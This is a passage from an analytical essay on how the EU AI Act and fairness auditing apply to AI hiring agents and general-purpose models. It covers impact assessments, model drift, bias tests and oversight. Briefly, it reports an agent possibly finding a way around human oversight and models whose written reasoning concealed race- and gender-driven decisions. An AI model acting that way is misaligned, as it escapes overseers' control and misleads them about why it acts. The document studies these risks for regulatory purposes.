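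The duty applies to the first use of a system, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or one made by the provider. The deployer must update the information if it "considers" that any element has changed or is out of date. This works well for a credit scorer that does the same job every day. But suppose the council assesses its agent for hiring and later has it sort applications for social housing. The council has used the agent before, but the agent now affects a completely different group. The sensible reading is that the council must at least update its assessment, though the article leaves it to the council to notice the change. Gardhouse and colleagues add that an agent may change its behaviour often enough to need reassessment even when its job stays the same.

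### The draft template

Deployers will have to complete the assessment on an official form. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* introduced a draft on 16 November 2026. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which had called for clear and consistent guidance. The draft's questions follow the order of Article 27(1), and an explanatory notice covers who must do an assessment, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations. The consultation runs until 15 January 2027, and deployers must comply from 2 December 2027.

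Neither the Commission's outline of the template nor Uuk's summary singles out agents or general-purpose systems. The AI Office invited deployers to try the template on their own systems. If too many volunteer, it will aim for a balance of uses, deployer types and sizes, and Member States. It does not list the type of system among these criteria, so it could finalise the template before anyone has tried it on an agent. A question about which accounts, databases and websites a system can reach would make a deployer's list of affected groups much easier to check.

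### The right to an explanation

Article 86 applies to more deployers than Article 27 does, including private employers. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, again except for critical infrastructure. A person can obtain an explanation from the deployer if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision clearly and meaningfully. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so the manager's free choice among the agent's five candidates would not defeat a claim.

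A rejected applicant can use this right fairly easily. A person the agent skipped would first have to find out, then show that the employer had made a decision about them. They could argue that by interviewing only the agent's five candidates, the employer had rejected everyone else the agent considered. The employer could reply that someone who never applied has lost nothing significant. The skipped person has the better argument on whether there was a decision, because the agent's selection determined who got an interview, but the employer's reply on significance is harder to answer. Even a successful claim would yield little if the employer had not kept the agent's criteria and search terms.

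The right to an explanation in Article 86 doesn't help the woman who asked a chat assistant about her benefits. If she relied on a wrong answer and never applied, the benefits office made no decision to explain.

### Does the group reappear once the use is fixed?

It may still be possible to identify the people a general-purpose system affects. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, accept that one cannot prescribe fair outcomes, such as a four-fifths ratio, before the context is known, but argue that the law can still specify who must gather information. In their view, providers should study how their development choices affect fairness and disclose whom they supply. Because deployers are closer to the people affected, they should evaluate the system in its actual setting and disclose information about its users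 and how it personalises its answers.

The hiring agent shows when this reply holds. If the manager tells it to rank 350 people who have applied, the group is the same as it was in 2021, and notice, explanation and measurement all work as before. If the manager tells it to search one site for supervisors within thirty kilometres and save every result, the employer again has a list of people, and could write to them or explain why the agent passed them over. But the employer couldn't calculate selection rates for men and women, because people who haven't applied haven't told the employer their sex. If the manager asks only for five good candidates, nobody can know in advance whom the agent will consider, and afterwards they can find out only from what the agent happened to record.

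A deployer can identify which people outside the organisation are affected if it both limits the task and keeps records. The Act requires some record-keeping but does not require an employer to define the pool of people before an agent starts searching. Users are harder to identify as a group. A benefits office that runs its own advice chatbot can ask claimants to log in and can check how the chatbot answers different groups. The provider of a chat assistant that people use for everything has no comparable list, and it could not restrict the assistant to one use without giving up the general-purpose product it sells.

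## Does a test still hold after the system changes?

An employer that gives its agent one defined task and keeps a log can test how the agent treats candidates, but the result is useful only while the agent behaves as it did in the test. The early rules required an assessment before use and another after a fixed period (New York) or a major change (Canada). The EU AI Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

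This schedule suits a CV scorer, which normally gives the same CV the same score until the vendor retrains it. The vendor knows when it retrains the scorer and can tell customers to test again. But an agent can start to treat candidates differently even when the employer has not rebuilt anything.

### What changes in a deployed agent

An agent consists of a model and the software around it, and several of these parts can change after a test.

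| Part | Who or what usually changes it | Possible effect on candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | The model's developer or the agent's seller | A new version ranks the same profiles differently |
| System prompt (standing instructions that accompany every request) | The seller, sometimes the employer | An instruction to work faster leads the agent to open fewer profiles |
| Tools | The seller, the employer or an outside service | A new search tool returns different people |
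| Memory | The agent's own work | After the manager turns down two people with career gaps, the agent stops proposing such people |
| Retrieved data | Websites and the people who use them | A networking site reorders its search results |

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes an employer that adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu. This may change the risks to candidates even though the code and training data stay the same. Providers also test updates on some randomly chosen users, so two recruiters at one firm could be using different versions on the same day.

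The underlying model can change several times within one audit year. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. An employer that completed its annual audit in July 2025 could have used all three before the next audit was due. Customers can often stay on a fixed version for a while, but developers eventually retire it.

An annual audit can hide such a change. Suppose an agent ranks 200 men and 150 women in the first half of the year and advances 80 of the men and 54 of the women. The seller then replaces the model. In the second half, the agent again advances 80 of 200 men but only 42 of 150 women.

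| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 36% | 0.90 |
| New model | 40% | 28% | 0.70 |
| Whole year | 40% | 32% | 0.80 |

The figure for the whole year just meets the four-fifths rule of thumb, although the version now in use fails it. An auditor who knew the date of the switch could calculate a separate ratio for each version, each based on fewer people.

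### Evidence that versions differ

The best-known measurements of how models change between versions are now mainly of historical interest. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions. Its accuracy fell partly because it responded less well to instructions to reason step by step, so a prompt that worked in March no longer worked in June.

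Fairness results can also depend on the model version. In OpenAI's study of users' names, older models had the highest rates of harmful stereotypes. That gives an employer some reason to hope that new models will usually be fairer, but not to assume it for its own task, since neither study measured how changing models affects who gets an interview.

Evidence about agents that change during use is thinner. A study by Rath proposed an index of stability for systems made of several language-model agents, and distinguished drift in meaning, in coordination between agents and in behaviour. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study showed the decline in stability to be measurable but not linear, and that current monitoring tools are not designed to detect it. A check every six months could therefore miss a sudden fall soon after the last test.

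### What counts as a substantial modification

The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment before selling it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, a reprint of the Act's definitions, describes this as "the process of demonstrating" whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43*, a page of its online edition of the Act, shows that providers of hiring systems do the assessment without an outside body. A seller that replaces the model in its agent is therefore also the first to decide whether the replacement requires a new assessment.

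Under Article 3(23), a change made after a system goes on sale or into use is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose that the provider assessed. Recital 128 gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example, so a new underlying model can surely count too.

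Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the tool to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. It is less clear whether the retailer could extend the tool to all its vacancies, or retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, without a new assessment. Such retraining can change how well the tool performs for some demographic groups relative to others, even though it may look like maintenance.

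The wording "not foreseen or planned" gives providers a reason to define the initial assessment broadly. A provider might write that it will install each new model when the developer releases it. It would then have foreseen the replacement, but not the effect on candidates of a model that did not yet exist. The sounder reading is that a plan covers a change only if it also sets limits on the effects and specifies how the provider will test them. Article 43(4) supports this reading for systems that continue to learn after sale. It exempts changes to such a system "and its performance" if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

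The high-risk duties begin in December 2027. Under the amended Article 111(2), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system already on the market by then must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A company that sells a hiring agent to private employers would therefore have a reason to describe each new model as a minor update.

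### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, faced the same problem with software that reads scans or monitors patients. Developers wanted to improve these products regularly, but a significant change could require a new application to the agency. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

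In a plan, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The testing section includes the results an update must achieve before release. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

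A seller of hiring agents could write something similar. For example, it might agree to replace the model only if the new version, run on a fixed set of test applications, kept every group's impact ratio above an agreed level and still found the qualified candidates. This would be much more informative than a promise to monitor updates.

The method is harder to apply to the hiring agent for two reasons. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before relying on it, while a hiring provider approves its own. Software that reads scans also has a narrow task, and doctors can often establish later whether the patient had the disease. There are no comparable correct answers to check against when an agent decides where to search and whom to contact, and a fixed set of applications would test only how it ranks applicants.

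A planned change to one product can also cause problems in others. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital system estimates surgical risk and passes its score to separate systems that advise on anaesthesia and watch for complications. The provider updates the first system under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. This changes the distribution of scores, so the monitoring system may perform worse even though nobody has altered it. A hiring agent that relies on another company's search or scoring tool has the same weakness.

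### When changing a model makes someone its provider

The EU has a separate threshold for companies that modify a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that the company's own training uses more than one-third of the computation used to train the original model.

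For example, if the original developer used 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the threshold would be one-third of that, or 10²⁴. A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original figure instead uses one-third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or one-third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

Few employers would come near these amounts. Writing a system prompt, connecting a calendar or giving an agent a memory doesn't train the model. Fine-tuning on a firm's past hiring decisions would use only a tiny fraction of the original computation, though it could teach the model to repeat the firm's old preferences. The one-third test is a reasonable way to decide who has the duties of a model developer, but it is almost no help in judging whether an earlier fairness test still holds. If the product is a high-risk system, the rules for those systems cover that question.

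### Can a drifting agent comply at all?

Nannini and colleagues argued in April 2026 that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways the provider can't trace. In their view, an agent may still choose from a documented list of tools, use information from earlier in a conversation or look up documents, as long as the provider foresaw and tested this behaviour. If the agent updates its model from what happens in use, the provider may need a new assessment unless the first one covered such learning.

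Nannini and colleagues are mainly concerned about behaviour that emerges without a deliberate update. An agent might combine tools in an unexpected way, build up memories that gradually alter its choices, or find a way around human oversight. The provider has to show that the agent still behaves as it did when assessed. A provider that cannot distinguish a lasting change from ordinary variation between runs cannot show this, or tell whether a substantial modification has occurred. They conclude that the agent then fails the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale.

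They called these requirements "already binding", but the July amendments have postponed them for hiring and the other uses in Annex III. The argument now concerns what providers must be able to demonstrate by December 2027. It also depends on the drift being untraceable. A seller could avoid much of the problem by keeping one model version, fixing the list of tools and clearing the memory after each vacancy, but this would make the agent less useful.

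Nannini and colleagues see a deeper conflict with EU product law, whose test for modified software assumes a distinct event such as a patch, but an agent's memory may change a little every day with no new release. Their objection is strong on gradual change. They also ask whether an agent that changes while in use has been "made available" again, as the general product guidance requires. Article 43(4) largely answers this, because it requires a new assessment after a substantial modification even if the current deployer keeps using the system.

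To make drift traceable, they propose that providers:

- save dated copies of the agent's tools, memory and operating rules
- compare its behaviour continuously with the results of the original assessment
- set limits that trigger a reassessment when the agent crosses them
- write down how they will decide whether a change is a substantial modification

The comparison for the hiring agent could use a fixed pool of invented profiles. Suppose the agent ran the same search 100 times in the original assessment and shortlisted one candidate with a career gap in 40 of the runs. If nothing had changed and the runs were independent, the agent would usually shortlist that candidate in about 30 to 50 of a later 100 runs. Shortlisting the candidate in only 20 would be strong evidence of drift. With only ten runs, a fall from four to two would be very weak evidence. The provider would have to repeat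 this for many profiles, and the test would not reveal changes in how the agent searched a live website.

Keeping the agent's memory also creates a privacy problem. Nannini and colleagues cite guidance from Spain's data-protection authority that an agent's memory should have strict retention periods and allow people's data to be erased. They believe a limited, auditable and erasable memory can satisfy both sets of rules. But once the provider has erased a candidate's data, it may no longer be able to reproduce the search in which the agent rejected her.

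### Are only standards and methods missing?

One reply to Nannini and colleagues is that the Act never relied on a single assessment. Article 9, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 9 Risk Management System*, requires providers to treat risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout a system's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, they must also actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale, check that it still complies and, where relevant, study how it interacts with other AI systems. So if a provider learned that women's impact ratio had fallen from 0.90 to 0.70, it would have to examine the cause even if the new model was not a substantial modification. On this view, providers lack only technical standards and reliable methods.

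Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) take a similar position in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*. They find that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice, and they want the unfinished standards to explain what accuracy, consistency and robustness mean for open-ended tasks. Providers can't measure drift without a clear baseline, which such tasks often lack.

Providers' duties continue after sale, but the lack of methods for meeting them is a serious obstacle. Nannini and colleagues say that no one has yet published the evaluation tools a provider would need to demonstrate compliance when a multi-agent system drifts. The European Commission's guidance and template for monitoring plans are due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties take effect.

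Some of the gaps are legal or organisational. The employer knows which candidates it interviewed and may know their sex, while the seller knows when it changed the model. Neither can calculate the two impact ratios in the earlier example without the other's information. Under Article 72, deployers may supply data for monitoring, but Schnurr notes that the Act largely does not cover how companies should tell each other about modifications. A dated notice of every model change would be easy for a seller to provide and would let an employer decide when to test again.

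Schnurr would exclude routine updates from the definition of substantial modification, so that providers are not afraid to improve their products. This would suit companies such as Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which are among the CERRE members that supported or advised the series. But Schnurr also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. That would catch gradual change better than judging each update alone, provided that the check compared the current agent with the one originally assessed rather than with last month's version.

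The continuing duties in Articles 9 and 72 apply only to high-risk systems. If the seller has consistently excluded hiring as a use of its agent, there may be no conformity assessment as a baseline, and the seller has no duty under these articles to monitor how the agent treats candidates. Schnurr describes HR staff who first use a general assistant to summarise CVs and then ask it to compare the applicants. The firm never decided to use the assistant for hiring, so there may be no original test to measure later changes against.

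## Can group metrics show whether a model or agent discriminates?

A firm that tests its assistant or agent for discrimination must decide what to measure. The early rules relied on group metrics, which are figures calculated separately for each demographic group, such as the selection rates used in an impact ratio. A group metric requires a defined outcome, a defined population and a group label for each person. Measures of error also require a correct answer to compare against, as when ProPublica checked COMPAS predictions against later criminal records.

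*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes three standard definitions of fairness between groups. Each needs different information when applied to hiring.

| Definition | What must be equal across groups | What the tester must know |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of candidates selected | Who was selected, and each candidate's group |
| Equalised odds | The share of suitable candidates selected, and the share of unsuitable ones selected | Also who was suitable, including among those rejected |
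| Calibration | The share of selected candidates who prove suitable | Also how the selected candidates performed |

An employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so it can seldom check equalised odds, even for a simple CV scorer. Real systems also generally can't satisfy several of these definitions of fairness at once, so a regulator has to choose. New York chose selection rates, which can be calculated without knowing how any applicant would have performed.

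Developers of a task-specific system usually test it by comparing its answers with known outcomes in examples they held back. Wang and colleagues explain that a general-purpose model has no such set of outcomes to test against. Its developers test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and may learn little from the results about how the model ranks candidates for a supervisor's job.

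### Where the EU AI Act relies on group comparisons

The EU AI Act sets no impact ratio or other numerical limit, but three of its articles on high-risk systems assume that a provider can compare groups. Article 10, as reprinted by activeMind.legal, requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm people's safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against the biases they find. The training, validation and testing data must be "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose and have suitable statistical properties for the people the system is meant to be used on. Early drafts required error-free data, according to Raman and colleagues, but the final text requires this only "to the best extent possible".

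A vendor of CV scorers can count the women in its past applications, but the text used to train a general-purpose model is not a set of records about individuals and, as Anthis and colleagues point out, has no identifiable target population. The seller of a hiring agent could still assemble a representative set of test CVs, so the duty to use representative data is workable for testing data even where it means little for the original training data.

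Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust. Under Article 13, the instructions that come with a system must state its expected accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. They must also cover performance on specific groups, but only "when appropriate" (European Commission, *Article 13*).

The Act defines performance as a system's ability "to achieve its intended purpose", according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the text. A seller that offers its agent for any office task therefore has no single measure of performance to compare between men and women, and would need a separate figure for each high-risk use. Even for one use, Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's measures of accuracy, consistency and robustness a poor fit for agents. If an agent is asked to find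 five good candidates, for example, there is no single correct list to check its choices against.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

European testers often lack group labels because data-protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age are not special categories, so an employer can compare men and women under the ordinary data-protection rules.

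The original Act let only providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's July 2026 amendments replaced that permission, in Article 10, with a broader one in a new Article 4a. The new permission also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. According to the amendments' recitals, a deployer's own actions can also cause bias. An employer can now, in exceptional cases, use data on its candidates' ethnicity to check an agent for bias, and the developer of the underlying model can run its own checks.

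The processing must be strictly necessary, and several conditions apply:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough
- the organisation pseudonymises the data and controls who can see them
- no other party receives the data or gains access to them
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever is sooner
- its records explain why it needed the data

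The first condition favours tests on invented CVs, because an employer must show why these would not be enough. The ban on sharing may cause more trouble. An employer cannot send its labelled records to the seller, which knows when the model changed, and may not be able to give them to an outside auditor either.

For everyone except providers of high-risk systems, Article 4a is only a permission. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, stresses that the change creates no duty to look for bias. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, lists special-category data among the areas where the amendments weaken or complicate safeguards. That concern is reasonable, since companies with no duty to test can now handle more sensitive data. But without such a permission, an employer could hardly measure ethnic disparities. The permission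 also doesn't supply missing labels for people who never applied.

### Testing with swapped names

Researchers usually test language models for discrimination with copies of a CV that differ only in a name suggesting a particular race or gender, rather than with real applicants' data. They ask the model the same question about each copy. The design comes from earlier experiments on human employers. Researchers don't need to know who should get an interview, because the copies describe equally good candidates. If one set of names consistently gets more interviews, the names are the cause.

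Early results were reassuring. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues used 116 written scenarios, including hiring and credit decisions, and found that telling a model to ignore race, gender and age worked well to reduce bias. In a large 2025 study that added job descriptions and locations, An and colleagues reported gaps of only 1–2% between groups.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether such results hold up when the request looks more like real hiring. One of its two sets of tests used 111 real CVs from information technology, with names changed to signal a Black or white, male or female candidate. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller open models. Every request included one of four instructions against bias, and the main results are averages over all four.

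The models showed little or no bias when given a simple request. When Karvonen and Marks added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2% to 11%. Every gap that appeared favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing all diversity-related phrases from Meta's culture description made little difference.

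For the three commercial models, the racial gap appeared and disappeared as the request changed.

| Request to the model | Racial gap in interview rates |
|---|---|
| Answer yes or no, with no company details | Close to zero |
| Answer yes or no, with Meta's details | 6–9% |
| Reason first, then answer, with Meta's details | None measurable |
| The same, but accept only the top 10% of candidates | The gap returns |

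The models' written reasoning did not reveal the discrimination. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning for those CVs never mentioned race or gender. An employer that checked for discrimination by reading the agent's stated reasons would have missed it.

The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, so the size and direction of the gaps may not apply to current ones. The tests also left out detailed job descriptions and covered only two races and two genders. A model can pass a simple test and fail a realistic one, even with the same instruction to be fair, and this result is more likely to last.

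### Why the results are unstable

A name-swap test can give different results for the same underlying model. Wang and colleagues note that prompting and fine-tuning can make one model behave very differently on what seems to be the same task. Weeber and colleagues found that the choice of cue, such as a name or an explicit statement, can also change the conclusion.

Some of the instability comes from how the metrics are calculated. A model that accepts or rejects everyone shows no gap between groups, even if it is biased. Karvonen and Marks had to use the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the "top 10%" test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly all the candidates. The overall acceptance rate also affects how serious a gap looks. If a model interviews 42% of one group and 30% of another, the impact ratio is 0.71, which fails the four-fifths rule of thumb. If it interviews 92% and 80%, the gap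 is still 12 percentage points, but the ratio is 0.87, which passes.

An employer can reduce the problem by testing the exact prompt, company details and selection limit it will use, so that the result applies to that set-up. A developer testing a bare model before release can't do this, because it doesn't know what its customers will type.

Even a perfectly stable name-swap test would miss much of what disparate-impact law covers. It detects whether a model reacts to a signal of race or gender, but would miss a neutral criterion that puts one group at a disadvantage. Suppose an agent marks down every candidate with a two-year career gap, and more women than men have one. Changing the name on a CV leaves the gap in place, so the male and female copies get the same low score and the test finds no difference between them. Raman and colleagues warn more generally that simple swaps can give absurd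 or misleading results if they ignore real social conditions.

Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks took names off the CVs and added membership of a college alumni group. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college signals things besides race, such as prestige.

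### Can a general-purpose model be fair in general?

Anthis and colleagues argue that better tests would not be enough, because no developer can guarantee that a general-purpose model is fair under any of the usual definitions.

The result of a group metric depends on the population. For example, a model might advance everyone with five years' experience. In one town, 50% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants have that much, so the impact ratio is 0.90. In another town, the figures are 50% and 30%, so the ratio is 0.60. The model applies the same standard in both towns, but it passes the four-fifths rule in the first and fails in the second. Developers can adjust a local hiring tool for its applicants, but this is harder with a general-purpose model because it serves many populations and tasks at once.

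Other definitions run into similar trouble:

- Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly, but the features that make two people similar for a loan differ from those that matter for a job.
- Counterfactual fairness requires the same result for a person if they had belonged to another group. Testing this means knowing how group membership shaped the rest of their CV, which is hard to establish even for one task.
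- Fairness through unawareness means keeping sensitive attributes out of the data. Ordinary text is full of clues to them, and language models can often guess an author's age, location and gender.

Removing an attribute from a model for one task can also make the model worse at another. A lender may want a model to ignore gender, while a doctor may need the same model to consider pregnancy. Raman and colleagues give the example of a model trained never to produce racist language, which might then be unable to find racially restrictive clauses in old property deeds.

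The argument is persuasive against any certificate that a model is fair for all purposes. It is much weaker against the early rules, which never required one. New York's law covers an employer's use of a particular tool for hiring or promotion, and Article 10 of the EU AI Act ties its data requirements to a system's intended purpose. Anthis and colleagues themselves favour tests for specific contexts. They acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically or measure how far a model could partly satisfy the fairness definitions in practice.

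Anthis and colleagues say that a developer would have to change how a model handles a sensitive attribute only while it performs a particular task, and that current methods can't do this. Karvonen and Marks came close. They compared a model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading) for text about different groups, and used the average difference as a "direction" for race or gender. While the model screened CVs, they moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups along that direction. The gaps between groups fell below 2.5% in every test and usually below 1%. The method also reduced the college effect, even though the race direction came from different data. This suggests that the models were responding to race and not only to prestige.

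A company could switch this edit on for hiring and off for medical questions. But the experiment covered only race and gender, with two groups for each, and one of the four open models lost 3.7 percentage points on a general-knowledge test. A seller that rents access to a closed model usually can't edit the model's activations.

### When the disparity arises before screening

All these tests start with a set of CVs, but the hiring agent first decides whose profiles to look at. A disparity at that stage can be missing from the later figures.

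Suppose there are 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women in the area. The agent's search finds 80 of the men and 20 of the women. The agent then advances 20 of the men and 5 of the women it found.

| | Qualified | Found by the search | Advanced | Advanced, as a share of those found | Advanced, as a share of those qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 80 | 20 | 25% | 2.0% |
| Women | 1,000 | 20 | 5 | 25% | 0.5% |
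| Women's impact ratio | | 0.25 | | 1.00 | 0.25 |

An auditor who counts only the people the agent screened gets a perfect ratio of 1.00, and a name-swap test of the screening step would also reveal no problem. Measured against the qualified population, the ratio is 0.25. Few people advanced, but the z-score is about 3.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The overall ratio is the product of the ratios at each stage, so 0.25 for the search and 1.00 for the screening give 0.25. If the agent had advanced 10 of the 20 women, the screening ratio would have been 2.00, strongly in women's favour, but the overall ratio would still have been 0.50. New York's audit would not reveal this, because the city exempts software that searches a bank of CVs for people who haven't applied.

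The two figures of 1,000 are hard to find in practice. An employer might estimate them from labour statistics, but first someone has to define "qualified" without relying on the agent. If the agent's own criteria wrongly exclude many women, counting only the people who meet those criteria will hide the disparity. A seller could instead have the agent search a fixed pool of invented profiles, as in a test for drift. The seller would then know the denominator, but only for that pool.

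### Agents that pass separately and fail together

Splitting the work among several agents makes a disparity harder to detect. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a paper from the bank Santander's AI lab, describes lending systems in which every component passes its own check while the whole system disadvantages one group.

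Their proof is a counterexample. Two groups of loan applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has "thin files", meaning little credit history, so estimates of their creditworthiness are less certain. Each component subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

cautious score = estimated creditworthiness − (caution × uncertainty)

Suppose two loan applicants both have an estimate of 0.70, caution is 0.3, and a component approves cautious scores of at least 0.55. The first applicant has an uncertainty of 0.30, scores 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.61, and gets the loan. The second has a thin file and an uncertainty of 0.65, scores 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.505, and does not. The local check tests only whether applicants with the same cautious score get the same decision, so every component always passes even though people with thin files get fewer loans.

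The paper also simulates 200 such components, which become more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses. The gap in approval rates grows from 5 to 41 percentage points, yet no check fails. When a central monitor watches the overall gap and restricts the most cautious components, the gap stays at 5.2 points. The components follow simple formulas and are not language models, and the monitor always knows the exact gap. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration, not an estimate of real effects on lending.

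The local check is also very weak. In the counterexample, each component's approval rates already differ between the two groups, so an ordinary group metric applied to any component could reveal the problem. The proof is therefore stronger evidence against consistency checks than against group metrics.

But group metrics can also fail when they are applied to each agent separately. Suppose one agent filters profiles, a second ranks them and a third contacts people, and women's impact ratio is 0.90 at each stage. Each agent passes the four-fifths rule, but the overall ratio is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.73, which fails. Anthis and colleagues cite Dwork and Ilvento for the point that two fair models do not necessarily make a fair system. The remedy is to measure the whole chain, which requires one party to have the figures from every stage.

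### Disclosure and evaluation instead of thresholds

For general-purpose AI, Raman and colleagues would replace thresholds such as the four-fifths rule with the duties to disclose and evaluate described earlier.

If many employers use the same model, it may reject the same person repeatedly for the same bad reason. No single employer's figures would show this, but a provider's duty to disclose which companies use its model could let an auditor look for it. Deployers would keep data on their users' demographic groups separate and under tight control, and could share it only with auditors and public agencies. In the EU, giving them access may conflict with Article 4a's ban on letting other parties access special-category data.

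They also want several kinds of evaluation, because each misses something. These differ in whether they happen before or after release, use real or artificial data, and involve the developer or outsiders. For a hiring agent, the seller could test the agent before release by swapping names on invented CVs, and an outside auditor could check it against past applications. After release, the seller could compare two versions on real vacancies, and candidates could report suspected mistreatment. These reports would come mainly from people who knew the agent had considered them.

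The main objection is that disclosure may change nothing. Raman and colleagues accept that transparency does not guarantee accountability, but they point to audits that led companies to change or withdraw products. New York already requires employers to publish impact ratios but does not require them to respond to the results. With a threshold, even a crude one, employers would at least know when to investigate.

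When an agent ranks a known set of applicants, the counts needed to calculate the ratio still exist, so there is little reason to give it up. It could trigger an investigation, as the Uniform Guidelines intended. Disclosure matters more when the agent also chooses whom to consider. An employer could then report how many people the agent found, opened, contacted and advanced, broken down by sex where it lawfully knows this, along with the prompt and model version. From the number of people found, an auditor could see that the search had found 80 men and only 20 women.

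## What changes when the system acts instead of advising?

Even if an employer had figures for every stage of a search, they would arrive only after the agent had written to some candidates and dropped others. A CV scorer leaves time for a check, because nothing happens to an applicant until a recruiter acts on the score. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that autonomy does not alter legal responsibility while a system only analyses and presents information. A person still makes the final decision, at least in theory, and the organisation has to train its staff not to approve every suggestion automatically. The difficulty begins when the user sets only the goal and the system decides how to reach it and then acts.

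### Safeguards built around a human decision

The GDPR's recitals give online recruiting without human intervention as an example of the solely automated decisions that Article 22 restricts. According to guidance from EU data-protection authorities, a decision still counts as solely automated if a person routinely approves the output. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

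In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 of the GDPR to some systems that only advise. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a lender had refused her. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that this does not require a human to be present, only that one be able to override the system. Article 14(4) lists what the overseer must be able to do:

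- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor how it works
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system, so that it halts "in a safe state"

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with enough training and authority, and monitor the system. The deployer must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

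Article 26(3) of the Act implies that deployers must implement the oversight measures that providers specify. It preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its staff "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which makes little sense if implementing them is optional. Gardhouse and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they read the Act as requiring providers to design and explain oversight measures but not clearly requiring deployers to put them into practice. The larger problem is whether a provider can specify measures that work for an agent.

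### Where the hiring agent makes a decision

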